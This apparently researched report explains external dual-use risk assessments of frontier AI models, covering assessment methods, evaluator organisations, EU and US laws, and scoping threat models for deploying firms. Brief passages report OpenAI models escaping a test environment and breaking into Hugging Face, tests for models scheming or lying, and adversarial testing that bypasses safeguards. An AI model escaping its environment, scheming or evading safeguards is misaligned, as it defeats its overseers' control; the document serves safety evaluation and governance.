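# External dual-use risk assessment for organisations that deploy frontier AI models

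## What an external dual-use assessment is and who provides it

In an external dual-use risk assessment, outside specialists judge whether a powerful AI model, as a particular organisation deploys it, could help someone cause serious harm by biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber means. The organisation may be a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains a model and usually also releases it. It may also be a deploying firm, such as a bank with an AI coding assistant or a laboratory supplier with a customer chatbot, which puts a model it did not train into its own product or operations. Most published assessments concern developers. Practice among deploying firms is less established, so any description of it has to infer a good deal from what developers do.

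A dual-use capability is an ability of a model that serves legitimate work and could also serve serious harm. Finding security flaws in software is a clear example, because a maintainer can use a list of flaws to repair a program and an intruder can use the same list to break in. The model does identical work for both, and the wording of the request may not show which of them sent it. Removing the ability would therefore hinder the maintainer as much as the intruder. An assessor, the outside person or body that carries out the assessment, also needs to do more than show that the ability exists.

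### From capability to remaining risk

A hypothetical company sells a code-review tool that runs on a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The assessor starts from a threat model, an explicit account of who might misuse the tool, how, and what harm could result. For example, a customer with little hacking experience might open an account under a false name, upload the code of a hospital's booking system and ask for flaws that an outsider could exploit.

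Uplift is how much the model improves that person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with the other tools available. If free scanning software already finds the same flaws, uplift is small, even if the model's answers are fluent. If the model finds flaws that the scanners miss and then writes working attack code, uplift may be large. The company's safeguards are measures that prevent or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting customers or monitoring their accounts. The risk that remains with these in place is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

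Developers follow much the same order in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes two stages. In the first, the developer tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give substantial help with developing a biological or chemical weapon. If the model crosses the threshold, the second stage is to apply those safeguards, test how well they work, and judge whether the residual risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

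The Frontier Model Forum adds that this last judgement depends partly on the deployment context. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research non-profit Transluce, similarly said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that a model's power, its use and who has access to it all matter. A developer makes its judgement with its own safeguards and customers in mind. A firm that connects the same model to new tools, or opens it to anonymous users, changes the conditions under which that judgement was made, so the firm cannot rely on the developer's documents alone.

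### How it differs from neighbouring services

The field's terms are loose enough that an organisation can buy the wrong assessment. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* complains that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities, so an organisation may complete a box-ticking exercise and believe it has passed something meaningful.

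The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) sorts assessments along two scales, the scope of the inquiry and its independence. Independence depends on how far the assessed company controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether anyone else sees the findings. A buyer can ask these questions about any proposal, whatever its title.

A dual-use assessment examines how someone could deliberately misuse a model, so its scope is narrower than that of a general AI audit, which may cover data handling, governance, reliability and legal compliance. It also differs from a bias audit, which checks whether a system, such as a tool that screens job applicants, treats groups unequally in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum sets a similar scope, excluding broader auditing, general performance tests and checks of regulatory compliance.

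Penetration testing can be confused with a dual-use assessment because both can involve hackers. In an ordinary penetration test, hired specialists attack the client's own systems to learn whether an intruder could get in, while a dual-use assessor tests whether the client's model would help an intruder get into someone else's systems. Export-control advice also uses the term "dual-use", but it is legal work on whether a government restricts the transfer of particular goods, software or technical data to particular destinations and users. A lawyer can complete it without measuring how much the model improves an attacker's chances.

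Some evaluations measure what a model can do, while others look for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned to it. NPR describes both, along with assessments of a company's safety procedures. Strictly speaking, dual-use assessment includes only the capability evaluations and tests of the safeguards against misuse. Several of the best-known assessors now put much of their effort into evaluating models for bad behaviour.

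### Three functions of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments into those that confirm the developer's work, those that test the same claims by different methods, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses different labels but includes an example of each.

#### Confirming the developer's work

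Here the assessor works within the developer's own approach and checks whether it is sound. The most direct way is to rerun the tests. Assessors rarely rerun all of them, and concentrate on those with results that are surprising, critical for safety, or close to a threshold. Rerunning tests can reveal implementation errors, or scores that shift with small changes in the wording of a question. It also takes time and computing power, and assessors can't expect results to match exactly, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

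In a methodology review, the reviewer checks whether the tests measure the right thing, without running them again. For example, the reviewer asks whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, and whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which the contestant hunts for a hidden string of text, measure offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Such a review will miss faults that appear only when the tests run. In a broader variant, which the Frontier Model Forum calls holistic review, the reviewer checks the whole argument from test results to the decision to deploy for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

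OpenAI's example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user could train it further until it reached a dangerous level in biology or hacking. OpenAI did this training itself to estimate the worst case, then gave outside assessors several weeks to examine the method and results. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. OpenAI chose review over independent testing because, it said, few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is a fair practical reason, but it means the public has only OpenAI's own estimate, improved by the review, and no independent estimate to compare it with.

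#### Testing by different methods

An assessor can instead bring its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls this robustness assessment and includes adversarial testing in it, where the assessor tries to bypass a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use.

Before the release of GPT-5, several outside organisations tested the model's ability to plan laboratory work, carry out cyber attacks and work on its own for long periods. One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI gave the biology and cyber testers versions of the model with and without its safeguards. Testing the version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model, while testing the version with safeguards gives results closer to what an ordinary customer would encounter.

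#### Supplying missing expertise

The remaining function is more to supply expertise the developer's staff lack than to check a claim. A software company may employ few people who have worked with dangerous pathogens, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of subject specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a model trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their scenarios gave OpenAI realistic workflows, which fixed question sets lack. However, the novice scores are expert opinion, because nobody in the exercise watched a novice attempt the work.

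#### Whose list this is

The Forum represents developers, and its report describes what member firms do or have considered, without claiming to set a standard. The list favours developers by omitting any function that would let an outside assessor delay a release. Each function on it informs a decision that the developer makes, at a time and depth the developer chooses. The Forum does acknowledge that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

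Buck works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that itself reviews developers' safety work. Buck's *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* divides the field differently, separating generating facts (such as by testing a model for dangerous abilities) from analysing evidence (such as by judging whether a developer's case for safety stands up). Buck finds it odd that the literature on AI auditing so often combines these tasks, because they require different skills, and expects the company itself to supply most of the facts relevant to its risk.

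The point probably applies more strongly to deploying firms. A firm that did not train the model can seldom commission new laboratory-grade evidence about it. It can pay for a critical review of the developer's evidence and for tests of its own configuration, and these may be separate contracts with different suppliers.

### Who does the work

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals. They work in three kinds of institution, which differ considerably in what they offer and to whom.

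The best-known non-profit assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in California. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR says it is funded by donations, though companies give it access to models and free usage for its research. In August 2026, at OpenAI's request, two METR employees and a contractor examined how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software; METR took no payment, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

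METR's recent work leans towards the risk that AI agents act against their developers' wishes, so it may be less useful to a reader who wants help with misuse. Its Frontier Risk Report, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covered this risk from agents inside those companies, as METR's *Why donate?* explains. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at intervals suits this risk better than assessing a single model at its release. Apollo Research leans the same way, and its best-known tests are for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own aims. Of these organisations, SecureBio works most closely on biological misuse, and OpenAI has used its virology test as outside evidence.

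**Commercial firms.** Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 and published its findings after OpenAI reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. Vals AI builds benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how well models do professional work in particular industries. Scale AI, whose main business is data for training models, became the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI safety institute in February 2025. Under the arrangement announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, model builders of all sizes could use the resulting tests and choose whether to share their results with government institutes.

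The largest entrant is the consulting company Accenture. In January 2026 it agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). On 18 September Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a partnership to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, with evaluators working inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Accenture also has an interest in the success of Anthropic's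 Claude models, because it has a business practice devoted to them. Anthropic announced when the two companies expanded their commercial partnership that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training for this practice.

OpenAI has since begun a first phase of its own, signing four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

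**Government institutes.** The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) test frontier models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI works with both. The US centre has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Buck classes as fact generation that drew on no company secrets. The institutes do not sell their services, but a deploying firm can use what they publish.

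A deploying firm therefore has few providers to choose from. Vals AI comes closest to offering a ready-made product. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* describes businesses using it to decide which model to deploy and to keep measuring it afterwards, though 8VC, as an investor, has an interest in describing Vals favourably. The tests also measure competence at professional tasks, so a model could rank first and still give serious help to someone planning a poisoning. Scale AI's programme was to cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, although its research arm had earlier worked on measuring dual-use knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Accenture already helps businesses deploy AI and now tests a developer's safeguards, which makes it an obvious candidate to combine the two, but the evaluation work it has announced is for developers. A deploying firm that wants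 a dual-use assessment in 2026 will most likely have to commission a bespoke one.

### The size of the sector in 2026

METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years. METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding, from 20 employees when TIME visited in early 2024 to fewer than 50 full-time staff now.

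Vals AI has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC. In August it announced a $40 million funding round at a $400 million valuation, and it says its revenue is eight times that of all 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Krishnan's *Series A* (2026) presents the round as a response to the mismatch between the trillions invested in building AI and the comparatively little invested in measuring it.

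Both are small beside the sums in the September partnership. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year from each company, or about $100 million in the time it took METR to collect its $71 million of pledges. These investments are expectations and cover evaluation capacity in general, so they are not a budget for dual-use testing. The sums here also can't be added up to give a total for the sector, because they mix donations, venture capital and corporate spending plans, and much of the money will go to work on other risks. In July 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) described a field of relatively small organisations, vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. The new money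 has increased the scale of funding, but the risk of dependence largely remains because the largest sum comes from a developer and its commercial partner.

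## When an outside assessment is required

The main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union do not require a firm that only uses someone else's model to commission an outside dual-use assessment. The duties fall on developers, few of whom have to hire an outsider. Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028. In the EU, developers of the most capable models who have signed a voluntary code must let outsiders test those models, with two exceptions. California and New York require only disclosure.

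To work out which rules apply to it, a client needs to know how much computing power was used to train its model, how much of that it added itself, and its corporate group's yearly revenue. The laws measure computing power in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The main American threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the European one is 10²⁵.

### Auditing compliance and testing the model

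Suppose a developer has promised in its published safety framework to test every new model for virology skills before release. A compliance auditor asks for records to check whether the test took place, whether it came before the release, and whether the responsible executive saw the result. The auditor may never use the model, whereas an assessor who tests the model gives it virology problems and scores the answers. Because the auditor checks only whether the developer kept to its framework, a developer can pass the audit with a poor one, such as one with a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it.

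An outsider can also judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Only a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require that.

| Rule | Who is covered | What an outsider must do | From | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, if the provider has signed the Code and no exception applies | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
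| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Audit compliance every year | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | Nothing | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | Nothing | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Check whether internal controls work | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |
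| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | Audit compliance; for very large developers, also judge adequacy | Not in force | $1 million per violation per day |

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market is its "provider". Extra duties apply if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

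Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. A provider can read this as allowing its own staff to do the work. The requirement to use outside assessors comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

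A provider that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; offensive cyber use; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. A dual-use assessment covers the first two.

One exception, judged separately for each risk, covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It applies only if the earlier model went through the full assessment, the new one scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider knows of no difference that would raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that is better at biology could not qualify for biological risk.

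The other exception applies when the provider looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The search must have started early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could matter a good deal. A provider that hopes to rely on it should keep a record of whom it approached, when, and why each evaluator was unsuitable or declined.

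A company can stay outside the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show by other means that it meets Article 55. It has no explicit duty to hire an outside assessor, though the Commission can still evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines apply to breaches of the Act rather than the Code, so a signatory that skips an outside evaluation isn't automatically fined, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

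### Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its audit duty to a "large frontier developer". The term means a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore meet the revenue threshold if it belongs to a large group.

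The Act comes into force in two stages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A requirement to file with the state and protections for whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo an audit start on 1 January 2028. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, but the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

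The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The report must cover

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations;
- its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to apply them;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

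The list doesn't require the auditor to measure what a model can do. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that also earns money from deploying the developer's models could be the auditor.

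Illinois law can require outside testing indirectly. A developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If the developer promises there that an outside laboratory will test every major model for biological misuse, the promise becomes enforceable, because Illinois law makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer may respond by making the promise vaguer, which would leave the auditor with less to check.

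The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance, which it attributes to California, New York and parts of the EU AI Act, to independent verification. That is fair as a comparison of statutes, but the EU Code requires work that is more relevant to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, since its evaluators have to test the model.

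### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much the same developers as the Illinois Act, which the legislature largely modelled on them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and issue a transparency report when it releases a new model. In California, the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

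Neither California nor New York requires an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the assessors and don't require developers to hire one. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. That seems right for disclosure, but the audit requirement would come from Illinois alone.

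### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising it, as an analysis in the National Law Review explains. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

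1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems by themselves.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

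The third layer is closer to an audit than to a test of the model, though an auditor could hardly tell whether a company's monitoring for biological threats works without testing some of it. The Accord lets the company and its auditor decide whether to do such testing. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, what methods to use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

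After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee review by the January date. Details in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) suggest that the immediate worry is models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. A signatory could probably meet these milestones with an auditor who does little work on deliberate misuse by customers.

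The federal government also has an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described an August meeting at the White House where officials and the largest AI companies tried to clear up confusion about the rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework's release so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't check whether it requires an outside assessment, so one that is close to releasing a frontier model should ask the administration directly.

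### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two levels of outside scrutiny. Both depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and on a company's finances over the previous 36 months.

The bill would define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. Starting within a year of the bill becoming law, each large developer would have to retain an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own framework. This requirement is similar to the Illinois audit.

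The bill would require a very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no established method for weighing the two, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model.

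The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will correct any failings, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. None of this explicitly requires the verifier to run capability tests. But a licence applicant would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and Commerce could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, so some testing seems likely.

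Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. But leaving those standards out means a developer can't yet know what an assessment would involve. Much would depend on regulations that Commerce would have 180 days to write.

The bill is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*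 (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises press reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring regard the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A developer can use the bill to plan its record-keeping, but the bill gives it no reason yet to buy an assessment.

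### When a deploying firm becomes a provider

In the EU, a firm that modifies a model can take on the duties of a provider. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the firm as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

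Developers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (model weight) for every token (short piece of text) in the training data. When a firm retrains all of a model's parameters, the parameter count is the same as in the original training, so the test compares only the number of tokens. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm reaches the threshold at 5 trillion, far more than an ordinary company has.

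The legal compute threshold is a poor guide to misuse risk. Removing a model's trained refusals or training it on specialist pathogen data takes very little computing power, so a firm can make a model considerably more dangerous while staying well below the threshold. Any firm whose modification affects safeguards or involves hazardous subjects has good reason to commission an outside assessment, even if the law doesn't require one.

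Under the guidelines, a firm can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. This happens if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, and the firm builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU. The firm should check the licence for territorial limits before signing it.

### Contracts, public buyers and insurers

For most deploying firms, the demand for an outside assessment will come from a business partner, if it comes at all. Few of the contracts that require one are public.

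Developers' terms don't usually require customers to hire an outside assessor, but they do restrict how customers use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons or malicious software, and a firm that offers such a model to its own users has to keep them within those limits. The terms also allow the developer to cut off access, and a firm that faces suspension over its users' behaviour would be in a stronger position with an outside test of its safeguards.

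Customers may ask for more. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22 directed federal agencies to seek contract terms that let them keep testing and monitoring the AI they buy. This gives the agency a right to test but leaves open whether the vendor must use an outside assessor. Private buyers often send questionnaires that refer to general standards from NIST, the US standards institute, or ISO, its international counterpart. A certificate for one of those standards mostly covers how a company manages AI, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out whether a code-review tool would help an attacker break into the hospital's systems.

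Some specialist insurers offer AI cover tied to an assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which calls for outside testing and includes controls against cyber and catastrophic misuse. Meanwhile, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, so a firm may find at renewal that it has lost cover it assumed it had.

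Before commissioning an assessment, the firm should get the demand in writing and ask what kind of evidence will satisfy it. "Independent AI audit" in a tender could mean a review of policies or several weeks of adversarial testing, at very different prices. The firm should also ask whether the developer's published evaluations will be enough, and whether the assessor must examine the model alone or the finished product, including its tools, filters and customers.

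### Three cases

#### A developer with revenue above $500 million

A hypothetical developer has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sells it in the United States and the EU, and will earn $800 million in 2027. The requirement for an outside test comes from the EU. Because the model is well above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must first have independent evaluators test it if it has signed the Code, unless one of the exceptions applies. The largest possible fine for breaching the Act is 3% of turnover, which for this developer is $24 million.

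In the United States, the developer already has to publish its framework and transparency reports under California law. New York's rules follow in January 2027, when it must also file a disclosure statement in Illinois. The Illinois audit duty starts in January 2028, because the developer's 2027 revenue is over the $500 million limit. If its revenue had first passed that limit in 2028, it would have qualified at the start of 2029 and the duty would have begun that April.

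The developer should therefore plan for a test around each major release and a yearly audit. Illinois doesn't expressly forbid using one supplier for both, but an auditor that helped run the testing programme would be partly checking its own work. The White House Accord adds no requirement because the developer hasn't signed it. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer would need a compliance audit if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. At $800 million a year, it would be too small for the licensed verifiers.

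#### A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model

A laboratory supplier downloads a model with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. To build a customer chatbot, the supplier trains the model further on 100 million tokens of product manuals and laboratory protocols.

The original training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk. The supplier would become a provider if it used more than a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It used about 2.4 × 10²⁰, some 50,000 times less, so it does not become a provider. The American thresholds don't apply either, because even the original training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

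The position in Illinois would be less clear with a larger model. The Illinois General Assembly counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the supplier had fine-tuned a model that had already taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the combined total would be over the limit, and one could argue that the supplier had trained a frontier model. One could also argue that a frontier developer must have used that much computing power itself, which seems closer to the law's purpose. The dispute would matter for the audit only if the supplier's group earned more than $500 million a year. A large bank or drug company that fine-tunes the biggest open models should get a legal opinion before 2028.

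This supplier has an unusually strong reason to have its system tested, even without a legal duty to do so. It has added laboratory protocols to a model and given customers access, and the original developer did not test the new data or the chatbot's filters.

#### A firm that only calls a model through an interface

A bank gives its programmers a coding assistant that sends requests to a developer's model over the internet. Because the bank hasn't trained a model, it isn't a provider of the model in the EU or a frontier developer in any of the three states, however large its revenue. If it starts using the developer's fine-tuning service, it should work through the previous case.

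The bank very probably has no disclosure statement to file under the Illinois Act, because the duty to file falls only on large frontier developers. Its lawyers might still worry about the penalty for operating without a filed statement, which applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state. But that penalty covers disclosures "as required by this Section", and the Section requires them only from large frontier developers.

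Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would put its lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' tools. The Act could still affect the bank, because an emergency order could restrict a model's deployment to particular users or purposes, and would bind anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer. A bank that depends on one model should have a replacement ready.

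For now, the bank's obligations come from its contracts with the developer, its insurer and its own clients. If none of these requires an outside assessment, the bank can decide for itself whether to commission one, and the decision will depend mainly on what the assistant can access and who can use it. An assistant that only suggests code to vetted employees gives an outsider little to exploit. If it can scan networks, or if the bank also offers it to business customers, an outside assessment may be justified even though no statute requires it.

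## Setting the scope and choosing a framework

The scope of an assessment is a short written agreement between the client and the assessor on which kinds of misuse the assessor will examine, in which product, and how the client will use the findings. Developers' safety frameworks and the published standards help with parts of the scope, but none covers everything a deploying firm needs.

### The laboratory-assistant company

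A hypothetical company sells software to laboratories. In March 2027 it plans to give 400 customer laboratories, with about 4,000 users in total, an assistant that runs on a frontier model. The company reaches the model through the developer's interface and has not trained it further. Users ask about methods and upload their own protocols. The assistant then passes a draft plan to experiment-planning software, which breaks it into steps, checks it for gaps and books equipment. The software doesn't operate any machines, although the company hopes to add this ability later.

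During a trial, the developer's biology filter kept blocking harmless questions about routine microbiology. The developer agreed to relax the filter for the company, which put its own filter in front of the assistant. The company checks that each laboratory is genuine, but laboratory managers create the accounts, so it doesn't know who the individual users are. No law requires an outside assessment, but one of the company's customers, a hospital group, has asked for one.

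### Listing the domains

"Dual-use" is too vague a term to put in a contract on its own. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) noted that AI policy had no standard definition of a dual-use capability, and many of the experts interviewed for the paper found the existing definitions too vague. The paper defaulted to the definition in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order named help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyber attacks, and evasion of human control by the AI itself. A misuse assessment does not cover the last of these.

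For each remaining domain, the client should decide whether to test it, only review the developer's evidence, or leave it out, and give a reason. The laboratory-assistant company would test for biological and chemical misuse because its product helps people plan experiments. It would review the developer's cyber evidence and check that the assistant can't run code or reach outside networks. For radiological and nuclear misuse, it would only review the developer's evidence, since it adds no relevant data or tools. That reason would no longer hold if the company later signed up laboratories that handle radioactive material.

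### Writing a threat model

Each domain the assessor will test needs at least one threat model. It should identify the actor, the actor's skill, the route to harm, the bottleneck that stops most people who try, and the harm.

For the laboratory assistant, the actor might be a technician with a basic science degree and a genuine account at a customer laboratory. The technician presents a harmful project as ordinary research and uses the assistant to turn published material into a workable plan. The bottleneck is practical know-how, because written methods omit many details and a novice often can't tell why an experiment has failed. The harm would be the release of a known pathogen. This is enough detail for the client's managers, but the assessor's biologists will need a fuller version, which they should not share.

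The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers turn such an account into a test. They choose the broad risks, work with specialists on detailed scenarios based on past cases and expected model abilities, and then design evaluations to match. The bottleneck largely determines which evaluations are worth running. If a lack of practical skill stops novices, a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence of danger, while a low score on practical troubleshooting is good evidence of safety.

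That inference depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck. If novices fail for some other reason that the model can help with, a reassuring result means very little. The Forum's alternative is to simulate a large part of the scenario from start to finish, which avoids the assumption but takes much more time and expertise. A client with a small budget will usually have to test a bottleneck, so it should ask a second specialist to challenge the choice before testing starts.

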